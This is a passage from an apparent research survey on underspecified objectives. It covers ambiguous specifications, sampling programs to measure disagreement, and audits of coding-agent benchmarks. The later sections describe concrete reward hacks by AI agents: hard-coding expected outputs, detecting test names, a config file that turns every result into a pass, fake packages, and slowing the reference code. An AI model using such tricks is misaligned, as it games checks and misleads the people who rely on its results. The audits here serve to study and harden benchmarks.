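Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from a replication, in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. A small change to training can settle the ambiguity while barely changing the scores. If 2% of levels had randomly placed coins, an agent that ignored the coin and missed about 40% of them would lose only 0.8% of the available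 reward, so a high-scoring set with a tolerance of 1% would still include it.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to recover both interpretations in *CoinRun* without changing the original training levels. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without reward. An algorithm called ACE compared what the agent saw there with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training, and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then look at one typical image for each candidate and choose the intended one. The table shows how often four agents collected a randomly placed coin.

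| Agent | Coins collected |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the reward | 71.70% |

A single choice by a person added about six points to the score of the agent that tried to satisfy both rewards. However, ACE is proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues tested it on a game whose two interpretations were already well known. They also did not compare it with an agent trained directly on moved coins, so it is unclear how many of the remaining misses came from poor play and how many from a poorly learned reward.

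Gross and colleagues reserve the term Rashomon set for policies that behave identically. They trained 100 policies to imitate an expert taxi driver in a simulation, then used a formal verification tool to show that 82 of them behaved identically while completing five jobs. They then gave more jobs to five policies that relied on different information. At seven jobs, one always finished, one finished 94% of the time, one finished 18% of the time and two never finished. They were mainly interested in how such policies differ internally. Only the longer task bears on underspecification, because it shows that policies can behave identically in one setting and differently in another.

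### Asking about what the data left open

When an investigator has two plausible interpretations, the best cases to ask a person about are those where the interpretations differ. DivDis therefore requests labels for the examples on which its heads disagree most. In a test where each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, one label was enough to identify the better head. In tests with fully ambiguous training data, DivDis did better with four new labels than two other methods with 128.

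*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots that learn a reward from demonstrations. Suppose someone guides a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee, consistently keeping the cup away from a laptop but paying little attention to how close it gets to people. The robot's software assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features such as these distances, and tries to learn the weights.

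An earlier method by the same researchers sorts the features into three groups, using the variation in the demonstrations and a language model's judgement of which features are relevant. The new method keeps its estimates for the well-covered features, discards those for the underspecified ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then selects the pair of possible movements whose comparison should be most informative, and the person picks the better one.

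If the robot assigns equal probability to the person wanting the cup near people and wanting it far from them, a reliable answer about two movements that differ only in the cup's distance from people provides one bit of information. A question about the laptop would provide almost none, because the robot can already predict the answer. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is uncertain about.

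In simulations, the reward recovered by this approach performed 13.0% better after five questions than the one recovered by the standard method, which kept the misleading estimates. The advantage was 11.3% after ten questions, and the largest in any single case was 30.8%. In a study with 12 people, better-chosen questions and explanations each helped, and combining them helped more. But the researchers gave the robot the correct grouping of features, so the study did not test the whole process.

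Mistakes in the grouping also affect the questions. If the robot wrongly treats a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discards good information and performs worse until new answers replace what was lost. Explanations can also focus attention too narrowly. In simulations with only one underspecified feature, explanations helped at first, but performance later fell because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others.

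The method also needs a list of candidate features. In the vase example, it would be useful to ask the owner to compare a path along the edge with one through the centre. If the list includes the state of the vase, the owner's answer can settle whether breaking it matters. If the list includes only the path's length and whether the agent reaches the goal, every candidate reward scores the two paths the same, so the method has no basis for choosing that comparison.

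## Sampling many programs from one written specification

A person can settle what a specification leaves open only after someone has found the open points. For software described in ordinary language, a common way to look for them is to have a language model write many programs from the same description and compare how the programs behave. Here the description is the objective, and each program is a policy.

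*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a request for a function that sorts a list, which doesn't specify ascending or descending order. If some of the sampled programs sort in ascending order and others in descending order, the investigator has found a choice the request leaves open without having to think of it in advance.

### Grouping programs by what they do

The investigator runs all the programs on the same inputs and puts those with identical outputs in one group. Two programs that use different algorithms but always return the same results therefore count as one behaviour. Semantic entropy summarises the spread across groups as

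H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the programs in group i. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the measure for answers in ordinary language, which it groups by meaning. For ten programs in groups of 6, 3 and 1, the entropy is

−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332,

or about 1.30 bits. That is the same spread as about two and a half equally common behaviours. The entropy would be 0 if all ten programs behaved alike, and 3.32 bits if no two did.

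Entropy and occupancy Rashomon capacity are both measured in bits, but entropy depends on how often one particular model writes each kind of program, while the capacity depends on which policies are in the high-scoring set. The procedure also doesn't check that a program fits the description. The diversity-seeking searches described earlier could discard any policy below a minimum score, but a written description doesn't come with a score. The single program in the last group might therefore reflect a third reading of the description, or it might have a bug.

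Some researchers use the spread to look for bugs. If only one output is correct for a given input, two programs that give different outputs cannot both be right. The average error rate must therefore be at least half the probability that two programs disagree. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) uses a bound of this kind to test correctness. Across 16 models, the test detected two-thirds of the incorrect programs with no false alarms. Disagreement can therefore indicate either an unclear description or a faulty program, and the entropy alone doesn't show which.

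### Turning disagreement into questions and repairs

ClarifyGPT treats any difference between the sampled programs' outputs as a sign of ambiguity. A language model writes some test inputs, and the system makes many more by small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. If the outputs differ, the system groups programs with matching outputs, picks one from each group, and asks the model to work out why they differ and write questions for the user. It then adds the user's answers to the description and generates a final program.

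Mu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on 427 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. The system flagged 140 as ambiguous, and ten people answered its questions. The share of problems solved rose from 70.96% to 80.80%, or about 42 more problems. But the participants could see the tests that would grade the programs, so their answers may have been more useful than an ordinary user's. On a version of the benchmark with about 100 tests per problem, the share rose from 51.52% to 60.19%.

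Flagging every disagreement also makes the result depend on the number of samples. Suppose a description is perfectly clear, but the model writes a program with a bug 2% of the time. Ten samples would include at least one buggy program 18% of the time, 25 samples 40% of the time, and 100 samples 87% of the time. Drawing more samples would therefore make a clear description more likely to look ambiguous.

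SpecFix rewrites the description without asking anyone. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation*, designed it for descriptions that include a few examples of inputs and correct outputs. It works as follows:

1. Sample programs and group them by behaviour.
2. Choose the largest group that passes all the examples. If no group does, take a program from the largest group and correct it until it passes.
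3. Show the model the chosen program and the rejected ones, and ask for the smallest change in wording that would lead to the chosen behaviour.
4. Sample again from the new wording, and keep it if the programs agree more with one another and with the examples.

Across four models and three benchmarks, SpecFix changed 43.58% of the descriptions. The pass rate on the changed descriptions rose by 30.9%, or about 9 percentage points, which raised the overall pass rate by 4.09 points. Descriptions repaired for one model also improved other models' results by 10.48%, so at least some of the faults were in the text rather than specific to one model.

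Most of the benefit seems to come from matching the examples. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (2025), an earlier version of the same paper, tested the two goals separately with GPT-4o on one benchmark. Reducing entropy alone raised the pass rate by 0.9%, matching the examples alone by 4.2%, and doing both by 6.8%.

Lower entropy alone isn't enough, as one of the paper's cases shows. A description asked for a program to swap the case of all letters and replace the vowels, without making clear that these were successive steps. In 90% of samples, the program swapped the case of the consonants only. The example in the description supported the reading in the other 10%. The entropy was 0.47 bits, and rewriting the description to favour either reading could have brought it to zero. Without the example, someone rewriting the description would naturally have chosen the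 more common reading, which was wrong.

### How far apart the programs are

Semantic entropy ignores the size of the differences between groups. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, add this with the measure

Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ,

summed over every pair of groups, where dᵢⱼ is the share of inputs on which groups i and j give different outputs. (They count some differences between crashes as partial.)

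In the earlier example, suppose the lone program differs from the other nine on every input. The measure is 0.018 + 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.108 if the groups of 6 and 3 differ on one input in ten, and 0.27 if they differ on every input. The entropy is 1.30 bits in both cases.

He and colleagues also define a version that compares the other groups only with the group containing the first program, since a user would normally receive that program. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, this version ranked a wrong program as more uncertain than a correct one 81% to 84% of the time, depending on the model. Semantic entropy did so 61% to 69% of the time, but it used a language model to judge which programs were equivalent, so the use of distance doesn't explain the whole gap. The incoherence measure is a closer comparison because it also runs the programs, though it records only whether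 their outputs differ. It ranked the wrong program as more uncertain 53% to 69% of the time.

These results concern correctness, and a distance that predicts bugs well could still be poor at identifying which ambiguities matter. Two programs for issuing refunds might differ only when the amount is negative. If one test input in a hundred is negative, the distance is 0.01, even though this ambiguity could be the most expensive one in the specification. Requiring identical outputs is also too strict for tasks with several valid answers. On one such benchmark, He and colleagues grouped programs by whether they met certain stated conditions, and the figure fell to 67%.

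### Altered descriptions that still produce one behaviour

All these methods depend on an unclear description producing varied programs. Richter and Papadakis tested this by taking descriptions that other researchers had deliberately damaged and counting how often a model's programs still all behaved the same way.

Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) created the damaged versions of MBPP for *When Prompts Go Wrong*. They had GPT-4 rewrite each description in three ways, by making the wording ambiguous, leaving out a requirement, or adding a contradiction. One rewrite dropped the word "triangular" from a request for the volume of a triangular prism. Five researchers reviewed the rewrites and judged that 93% contained the intended fault, and the team corrected the rest by hand. The team also asked models whether descriptions were clear. The correlation between the models' answers and the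 right answers ranged from −0.1 to 0.55, so asking is not a reliable substitute for sampling.

Richter and Papadakis sampled up to 25 programs for each of 378 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which all 25 programs behaved identically on the benchmark's test inputs.

| Model | Ambiguous | Incomplete | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 61.6% |
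| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.9% | 48.4% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.8% | 43.4% | 50.0% |

The lowest figure is something of an outlier. With 10 samples it was 73.0%, the highest of the nine, and no other figure in the table fell nearly as far between 10 and 25 samples. Even excluding that figure, a method that looks for disagreement would have missed between two-fifths and three-fifths of the damaged descriptions.

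On average, programs from damaged descriptions disagreed 2.79 times as much as programs from the originals. But many tasks showed no disagreement at all, so an author can't rely on the average to judge one particular specification.

With ten samples, between 23% and 55% of the damaged MBPP tasks produced only one behaviour, and it failed the original tests, compared with 10% to 16% of the undamaged tasks. Failing here means differing from what the original author wanted. Some of these programs may be reasonable readings of the damaged text, and a contradictory description may have no reading that satisfies all of it. This doesn't weaken the result for measuring underspecification, because the original program was another possible reading and the samples did not reveal it.

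The effect was smaller where descriptions included examples. On LiveCodeBench, damaging the descriptions barely changed how often models settled on a single wrong behaviour, which was already common because the problems are hard.

The problem also occurs in unaltered descriptions. One MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, but the tests required the largest integer.

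Drawing more samples helps, as does raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. This table shows how often GPT-4.1-mini produced a single wrong behaviour on the undamaged tasks.

| Samples | Temperature | MBPP | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 24.1% | 12.1% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 19.6% | 6.7% | 52.2% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 11.1% | 3.0% | 32.4% |
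| 25 | 0.8 | 8.5% | 3.0% | 26.4% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 15.1% | 6.1% | 38.5% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10.3% | 3.0% | 30.1% |

The first row is the failure rate, since there is no second program to compare. Going from 10 samples to 25 takes two and a half times as much compute and removes about a fifth of the remaining cases on MBPP and LiveCodeBench. Even when all 25 programs match, the sampling bound allows for a different behaviour that the model would produce up to 11% of the time. Raising the temperature takes no extra compute, but it made little difference above 0.6 except on LiveCodeBench.

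Richter and Papadakis then simulated ClarifyGPT's conversations. A language model that knew the intended program played the user, and GPT-4.1-mini asked it questions until all the programs GPT-4.1-mini generated agreed. On undamaged MBPP descriptions, GPT-4.1-mini solved 75.8% of the tasks.

| Damaged MBPP tasks | Solved before questions | Solved after | One wrong behaviour before | One wrong behaviour after |
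|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 23.0% | 48.7% |
| Incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 32.3% | 48.7% |
| Contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 49.7% | 86.2% |

The questions helped, especially with incomplete descriptions. By the end, the programs agreed on every task, so the measured spread was zero, yet at least 48.7% of the tasks in each group had a wrong answer. This is partly because the questions come from differences between the model's own programs. If two programs misunderstand the task in the same way and differ only on empty lists, the model asks about empty lists, not about the misunderstanding.

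These experiments can't show which missing details the spread reveals, because the damaged descriptions have no list of what is missing. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) could support a finer test. It removes information from 419 LiveCodeBench tasks, leaving one to three gaps in each, and provides the question that would expose each gap and the correct answer.

### A confident sampler

A low entropy means that one model, at one temperature, nearly always writes programs that behave the same way. As with models retrained from different seeds, the objective may require that behaviour, or the model may strongly tend towards it even though the objective allows others. In the vase example, both learners have the same objective, but the one that always goes right has an entropy of zero and the one that chooses uniformly among the six paths has an entropy of 2.58 bits.

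A model asked to sort a list, without being told the order, will probably use ascending order every time. Most people who leave out the order want that, so the omission usually does no harm. In the MBPP task with the mixed list, the model was just as consistent, but the author wanted something else. The samples agree with each other in both cases, so only someone who knows what the author wanted can tell whether the omission matters.

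In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use semantic entropy to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. They state this limit explicitly, saying that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because its training data contained a common misconception.

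Sampling from several models makes it less likely, though still possible, that most of the programs share the same mistake. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) sampled six programs from each of two small models on easy LiveCodeBench problems. Among problems where at least three of the six programs were wrong, at least five shared the same wrong behaviour in 31% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. The figure fell to 6% when they took three programs from each model instead.

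Wei and colleagues show that the entropy of a sample combined from several models is the average entropy within each model plus a term for the disagreement between models. If one model always sorts in ascending order and another always sorts in descending order, the average is zero and the disagreement term is 1 bit. Sampling from either model alone would miss the ambiguity. But they studied problems with only one correct behaviour, so their results show that models make different mistakes. Models may differ less in how they fill a gap in a description, since they have learned many of the same conventions.

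### What a specification determines

Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026), in *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, begin with a definition that doesn't mention a sampler. They write a specification as

S = (B, ≺, ρ, Δ, Q).

B is a set of blocks, such as documents on data types or error handling, and ≺ records which blocks depend on which. ρ assigns rules to blocks, Δ is the set of decisions an implementer must make, and Q contains the decisions that the specification explicitly leaves open. A well-formed specification meets four conditions:

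- No block depends on itself, even indirectly.
- Each rule belongs to only one block.
- No block contradicts the project-wide constraints.
- Every decision is either determined or listed in Q.

A decision is determined if every pair of implementations that follow the rules resolves it in the same way. The determinacy of the specification is the share of its decisions that are determined:

det(S) = |Det(S)| / |Δ|.

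The implementations that follow the rules are the high-scoring set, with full compliance as the threshold. By this definition, a request to sort a list leaves the order undetermined, because programs that sort in ascending or descending order both comply. Sampling would give an entropy of zero if every model chose ascending order. The definition still depends on Δ, the list of decisions, which is limited, like a behaviour descriptor, to what somebody thought to include.

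Checking every possible implementation is impractical, so Grynets and colleagues estimated determinacy from how often AI models agreed. Their specification was a set of 18 documents for moving software from the Oracle database system to PostgreSQL. They had the same models convert the same 75 pieces of code with and without the specification.

| Measure | Without specification | With specification |
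|---|---|---|
| Agreement among three models | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Agreement between two models | 83.2% | 79.7% |
| Code that loaded without errors (two models) | 72.0% | 97.3% |
| Results matching the original database (separate test) | 19 of 42 | 19 of 42 |

The models agreed about as often without the specification as with it, because they already shared the usual conventions for this kind of work. No decision that the specification fixed showed a measurable gain in agreement. An investigator who saw only the right-hand column might therefore wrongly conclude that the specification determined about four-fifths of the decisions. The specification clearly had some effect, since much more of the code loaded with it, but that effect didn't show up in the agreement rates.

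Agreement can even rise when a specification has less effect. After one revision, the two models agreed more, and the researchers first recorded this as a success. But the models agreed more because both were following the revised rule less often. The researchers later found that compliance had fallen from 57% to 50% for one model and from 20% to 3% for the other.

A rule's position in the documents also affects how often sampled programs follow it. Compliance with another rule was 19% when the documents omitted it, 23% when it appeared in a paragraph at the end of a document, and 42% when the same words were in the main decision table. Nearly all of this effect came from one model. Moving a sentence doesn't change which implementations comply, so determinacy stays the same, but it can change what a sampler produces.

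Comparing against runs without the specification is the most useful addition to ordinary sampling, because it separates agreement that the text causes from agreement that would have happened anyway. The comparison needs many repetitions. When the researchers repeated identical runs on 25 pieces of code, the difference between the two conditions typically varied by 14.4 percentage points, and they had to withdraw several earlier findings. They found no gain in agreement from the specification, but they tested only one, written for the study, so this result may not hold for projects with less conventional requirements.

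Disagreement still helped to find faults. In a pilot study, differences between implementations led the researchers to twelve gaps in the specification. Three of these gaps caused errors that the database rejected. Each error appeared in only one implementation, and nobody had noticed the gaps that caused these errors when reviewing the documents.

If every model fills a gap in the specification the same way, neither more samples nor a comparison without the specification will expose it. Exposing it requires a program that complies with the specification but behaves differently, and ordinary sampling may never produce one. Richter and Papadakis suggest sampling methods designed to produce varied programs, much like the models trained to disagree in the previous section. Someone would then have to judge whether each unusual program really complies, because a search rewarded for variety can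 always produce more misreadings of the specification.

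## Attacking the tests that reward coding agents

Coding benchmarks make it easier to judge whether an unusual program is acceptable, because each task comes with a working solution for comparison. In SWE-bench, a widely used set of tasks, an AI agent reads a real bug report (an issue) from an open-source project and writes a patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the patch must pass two kinds of tests. Some fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already pass, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent does not see the project's own fix, known as the reference or gold patch.

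Developers use the same kind of test suite as the reward when they train coding agents. These tests are useful for studying underspecification because the score is exact, so the high-scoring set is every patch that passes. Anyone who suspects that a passing patch is wrong can also compare its results with those of the reference solution.

But a patch that differs from the reference is not always wrong. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three nested sets of behaviour. The tests check some behaviour, the task description requires more, and the reference makes further choices that the description leaves open. In one task, the reference accepted file names containing a colon, but the description didn't mention colons and no test used one, so a patch that couldn't handle them reflected a reasonable reading of the description. In another task, a test checked only that one compressed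 file was shorter than another, and a patch passed by cutting bytes off the end, which corrupted the file.

### Counting the patches that pass

Researchers studied which patches pass a test suite before language models could write patches. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, examined SPR and Prophet, two systems that repair bugs by generating many small edits and testing each one. They defined 16 search spaces for each of 69 real bugs in eight large applications, or 1,104 in all. The spaces differed in how many program statements the system could edit and which kinds of edits it could make.

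No search space contained a correct patch for 45 of the bugs. For the other 24, Long and Rinard ran both systems for up to 12 hours per space and checked every patch that passed. The table shows Prophet's results with its standard edits and with a wider choice of logical conditions.

| Application | Conditions available | Passing patches | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| php | Standard | 285 | 18 |
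| php | Wider choice | 447 | 13 |
| All others | Standard | 2,564 | 7 |
| All others | Wider choice | 10,968 | 6 |

With the standard conditions, php had about 16 passing patches for each correct one, and the other applications had about 370. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to php's test suite, which had 8,471 tests, over ten times as many as any other. A measure of underspecification should be lower when there are more tests, as the count is here. But the wider choice of conditions more than quadrupled the count for the other applications, with no change to their tests. The counts are also of different edits, many of which may behave identically.

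Searching a larger space also made correct patches harder to find. Prophet's standard space contained a correct patch for 19 bugs, and the first patch to pass the tests was correct for 15 of them. Its largest space contained a correct patch for 24 bugs, but the first to pass was correct for only 6. A wrong patch passed first for 11 of these bugs, and the search ran out of time on the other 7. Long and Rinard conclude that a repair system needs information beyond the tests to pick out the correct patches.

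### An audit that runs every exploit

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used a language model as the attacker. The audit covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that professional developers screened. These are the first 50 tasks in the dataset, all from two software projects, except one whose reference solution failed in Rajan's setup.

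For each task, the attacker received the issue, the tests that a fix must turn from failing to passing, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, which it was told not to submit. It proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue, and Rajan ran the ones the attacker was fairly confident about.

Rajan then compared each passing patch with the reference, first as text and then by running both. For the second comparison, another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked which of them the issue mentioned. Rajan calls a task hackable if it accepts a patch whose results differ from the reference's on at least one input. (This is unrelated to the test for hackable pairs of rewards described earlier.)

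| Attacker | Any patch passed | Hackable | Hackable on an input from the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference hidden | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last two rows are averages of three runs. The tests were the same throughout, so the range from 22.4% to 57.8% comes from the attacker and what it could see. Rajan concludes that a hackability rate describes the tests and the attacker together, and that auditors should name the attacker and repeat the attack.

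Some of the exploits are blatant. One patch searched the call stack for the names of two tests and changed the program's behaviour only when one of them was running. Another returned the text "memoryview" for every input of a certain type, because that was the test's expected answer.

Comparing patches with the reference fix removed some false alarms. On three of the 14 tasks that Sonnet 4 passed, its only passing patches were the reference fix, and counting them would have raised the rate from 22.4% to 28.6%. Sonnet 5.5 produced the reference fix more often when it couldn't see the reference, in 28 of 91 passing patches (31%), compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when it could see which fix to avoid. It labelled one of these patches "minimal true fix". When a bug is small, the shortest passing patch is often the correct one, though Rajan notes that the model may also have memorised some fixes from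 its training data.

Some false alarms remain after the comparison. One patch returned an empty result for an empty list, as the issue asked, but unlike the reference it didn't do so for other empty collections. Rajan read Sonnet 4's passing patches and judged that a clear hack had passed in 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%). Nobody read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5, so its 57.8% probably includes some patches that a developer would accept. The last column is stricter because it counts only differences on inputs the issue mentions.

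Rajan also looked at whether other models do better on hackable tasks. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of that gap arises because only passable tasks can be hacked. When Rajan compared the hacked tasks only with others that the attacker could pass, the result from one run was no longer clearly different from chance (p = 0.09). A modest effect remained when three runs were pooled (p = 0.014).

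### What more runs would find

The three Sonnet 5.5 runs found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks. Together they found 35 different tasks, 29 of them in at least two runs. Rajan does not estimate how many hackable tasks all three runs missed, but these totals are enough to apply the Chao1 estimator described earlier.

Six tasks appeared in only one run. The runs made 85 finds in all, which is possible only if 8 tasks appeared in two runs and 21 in all three, since 6 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 21 = 85. Treating each run as one sample gives

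35 + 2/3 × 6² / (2 × 8) = 35 + 1.5 = 36.5.

By this estimate, the three runs missed only one or two of the tasks that the attacker could hack. But three runs are a very small sample, and the formula gives only a lower bound. On average, each run found two tasks that the other two had missed, so a fourth run might well find more than one or two new ones.

Even an accurate figure would apply only to this model, with this prompt and three patches per task. If Sonnet 4 had found the same 11 hackable tasks in each of three separate runs, there would have been no rare finds and the search would have looked complete. But Sonnet 5.5 found at least 28 with the same tests.

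Probably 49 tasks have tests that permit a wrong patch. A test suite checks a limited number of inputs, so a patch can usually recognise those inputs, return the expected outputs, and do anything on the rest. If nearly every suite permits some wrong patch, the existence of one doesn't distinguish good suites from bad ones, so an audit measures how easily a particular attacker finds one.

This is still useful for comparing test suites if the attacker stays the same. Rajan had Sonnet 5.5 attack four newer benchmarks, usually once per task without seeing the tests and once after reading them. An attack that passed the tests counted only if it failed an additional check that the reference solution passed.

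| Benchmark | Tasks hacked |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 23 of 100 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 9 of 112 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 2 of 62 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 1 of 67 |

SWE-bench Pro V2 had the highest rate, although its maintainers had just spent 404 hours repairing or removing tasks. On another 35 of its tasks, a patch passed the tests, but Rajan's checks were inconclusive about whether it was correct.

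The search method matters here too. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which grades outputs such as fitted parameters, Rajan gave an agent up to an hour per task to find an exploit, and it found none in the 61 tasks that finished. Rajan then tried a simpler method on 40 tasks, corrupting the reference outputs by scaling, shuffling or deleting values and submitting the results. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, though neither the hour-long attacks nor the earlier ones had exploited any of these graders. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the rest of the answer was missing.

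### Wrong fixes in training data

An attack shows what the tests permit, but not how often agents submit wrong patches when nobody has asked them to cheat. SWE-smith, a project that generates training tasks for coding agents, released 5,016 records of agents' work that its developers had used to train the model SWE-agent-LM-32B. They had kept only records whose patches passed the tests. Rajan selected patches whose text differed from the reference, at most one per task, and ran 873 of them against the reference. Rajan then did the same with 485 patches from R2E-Gym, another public training set.

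| Result | SWE-smith | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference on some input | 60.7% | about 76% |
| Differs on a case the issue describes | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| Wrong fix, according to a model's review | 6.9% | 5.4% |

Only about one in nine of the SWE-smith patches that behaved differently from the reference was a wrong fix. Many of the others returned results in another order or formatted them differently. In 15 cases the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. Measuring the spread of behaviour would therefore greatly overstate how much harmful freedom the tests leave, even with a reference available.

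Some of the wrong fixes were serious. One removed a security check that required encrypted connections. Another checked for the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a hard-coded table. The 6.9% figure depends on the reviewer. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong fixes but added 32 more, which would make the rate 10.5%. No person checked these judgements, and the 12 software projects were not a random sample. In a third training set, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, Rajan used stricter confirmation and found wrong fixes in 9 of 384 patches (2.3%).

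### Checking patches that already passed

Yao and colleagues applied a similar idea to benchmark results. Their system, TestJack, breaks the task description into requirements, looks for ones that a passing patch may violate, and writes tests for them. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes and the patch fails. A second agent reads the description, without using the reference solution, and rejects any test for behavior the description doesn't require. TestJack counts the patch as wrong if at least one test remains.

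| Benchmark | Passing patches or solutions | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |
| All | 4,487 | 34.4% |

Removing the wrong solutions that passed the tests would lower the agents' overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. DeepSWE uses tasks and tests written from scratch, partly to avoid weak tests, yet it did much worse than SWE-bench Verified on this measure. It did better against Rajan's attacks, which hacked 8% of its tasks and between 22.4% and 57.8% of those in SWE-bench Verified. The methods differ too much for a strict comparison, but longer tasks like DeepSWE's have more requirements for an honest agent to overlook and may give an attacker fewer easy shortcuts.

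The two audits also disagree about DeepSWE itself. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and found that 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two models agreed that 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed only 12, or 0.9% of all the patches, compared with TestJack's 43.5%. Most of the disagreement therefore probably comes from how strictly each audit judged the differences, although they also used different models and patches.

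TestJack's results vary with the audit procedure. A reduced version audits a few patches per task and runs the resulting tests on the rest. Across DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, it marked 63.6% of passing work as wrong, compared with 43.2% for the full audit. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear task descriptions. A single test for an ambiguous requirement can reject many patches when it is applied to every attempt at a task.

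### One flaw that opens every task

Patches can also pass by interfering with the scoring. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, an automated auditor that reads a benchmark's code, looks for weaknesses and builds a working exploit. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving any tasks. SWE-bench, for example, runs its tests in the same environment as the agent's patch. An agent can therefore add a nine-line configuration file that the testing software loads automatically and that changes every result to a pass.

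Between them, the attacks give three different figures for the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that can be exploited: 22.4%, 57.8% and nearly 100%. BenchJack also found 219 separate flaws, but that total is a poor measure of the damage they could do, because most of them affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark.

Repairing the benchmarks stopped nearly all the original exploits. But when Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack again, it found new ones, and the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Further rounds of repair brought that share below 10% on all four, and to zero on two of them. The other benchmarks needed a redesign, for instance to separate the agent from the software that grades it.

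In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for exploits in 1,968 tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal. Three models tried to cheat without seeing the graders' code, and succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). A language model judged which successes were hacks, and the researchers found no false alarms when they checked the first 49 hacked tasks by hand.

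Many tasks had several different exploits. One task asked the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed it in three ways, and blocking any one would have left the other two. They installed empty software packages with the right names, started a dummy process that looked like the display server, or replaced the program that reports the resolutions with one that printed the expected text.

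To deal with this, Zhong and colleagues built a loop with three agents:

1. A hacker tries up to three times to pass without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the grader to block that exploit.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly, and the change stays only if the solver still passes.
4. The loop repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out.

After each repair, the hacker has to find a new exploit, as in the hockey search. On KernelBench, a benchmark for fast graphics-processor code, the loop cut the success rate of publicly known exploits from 62% to 0%. On Terminal Bench, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%, although the success rate of a stronger model attacking without hints fell from 39% to 17%.

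Three failed attempts are weak evidence that a grader is sound. Even if the attempts were independent, they would rule out only success rates above 63% at 95% confidence. The result also depends on what the hacker can see. One KernelBench task scores a program by dividing the reference's running time by the program's. Hackers that could read the grader exploited this twice by slowing down the reference, in one case earning a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. Hackers that couldn't read the grader didn't find the trick in any of 49 attempts.

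A later system, described in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), therefore gives the hacker the grader's latest code in every round. According to Rajan, the system cut the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%.

### Environments with planted exploits

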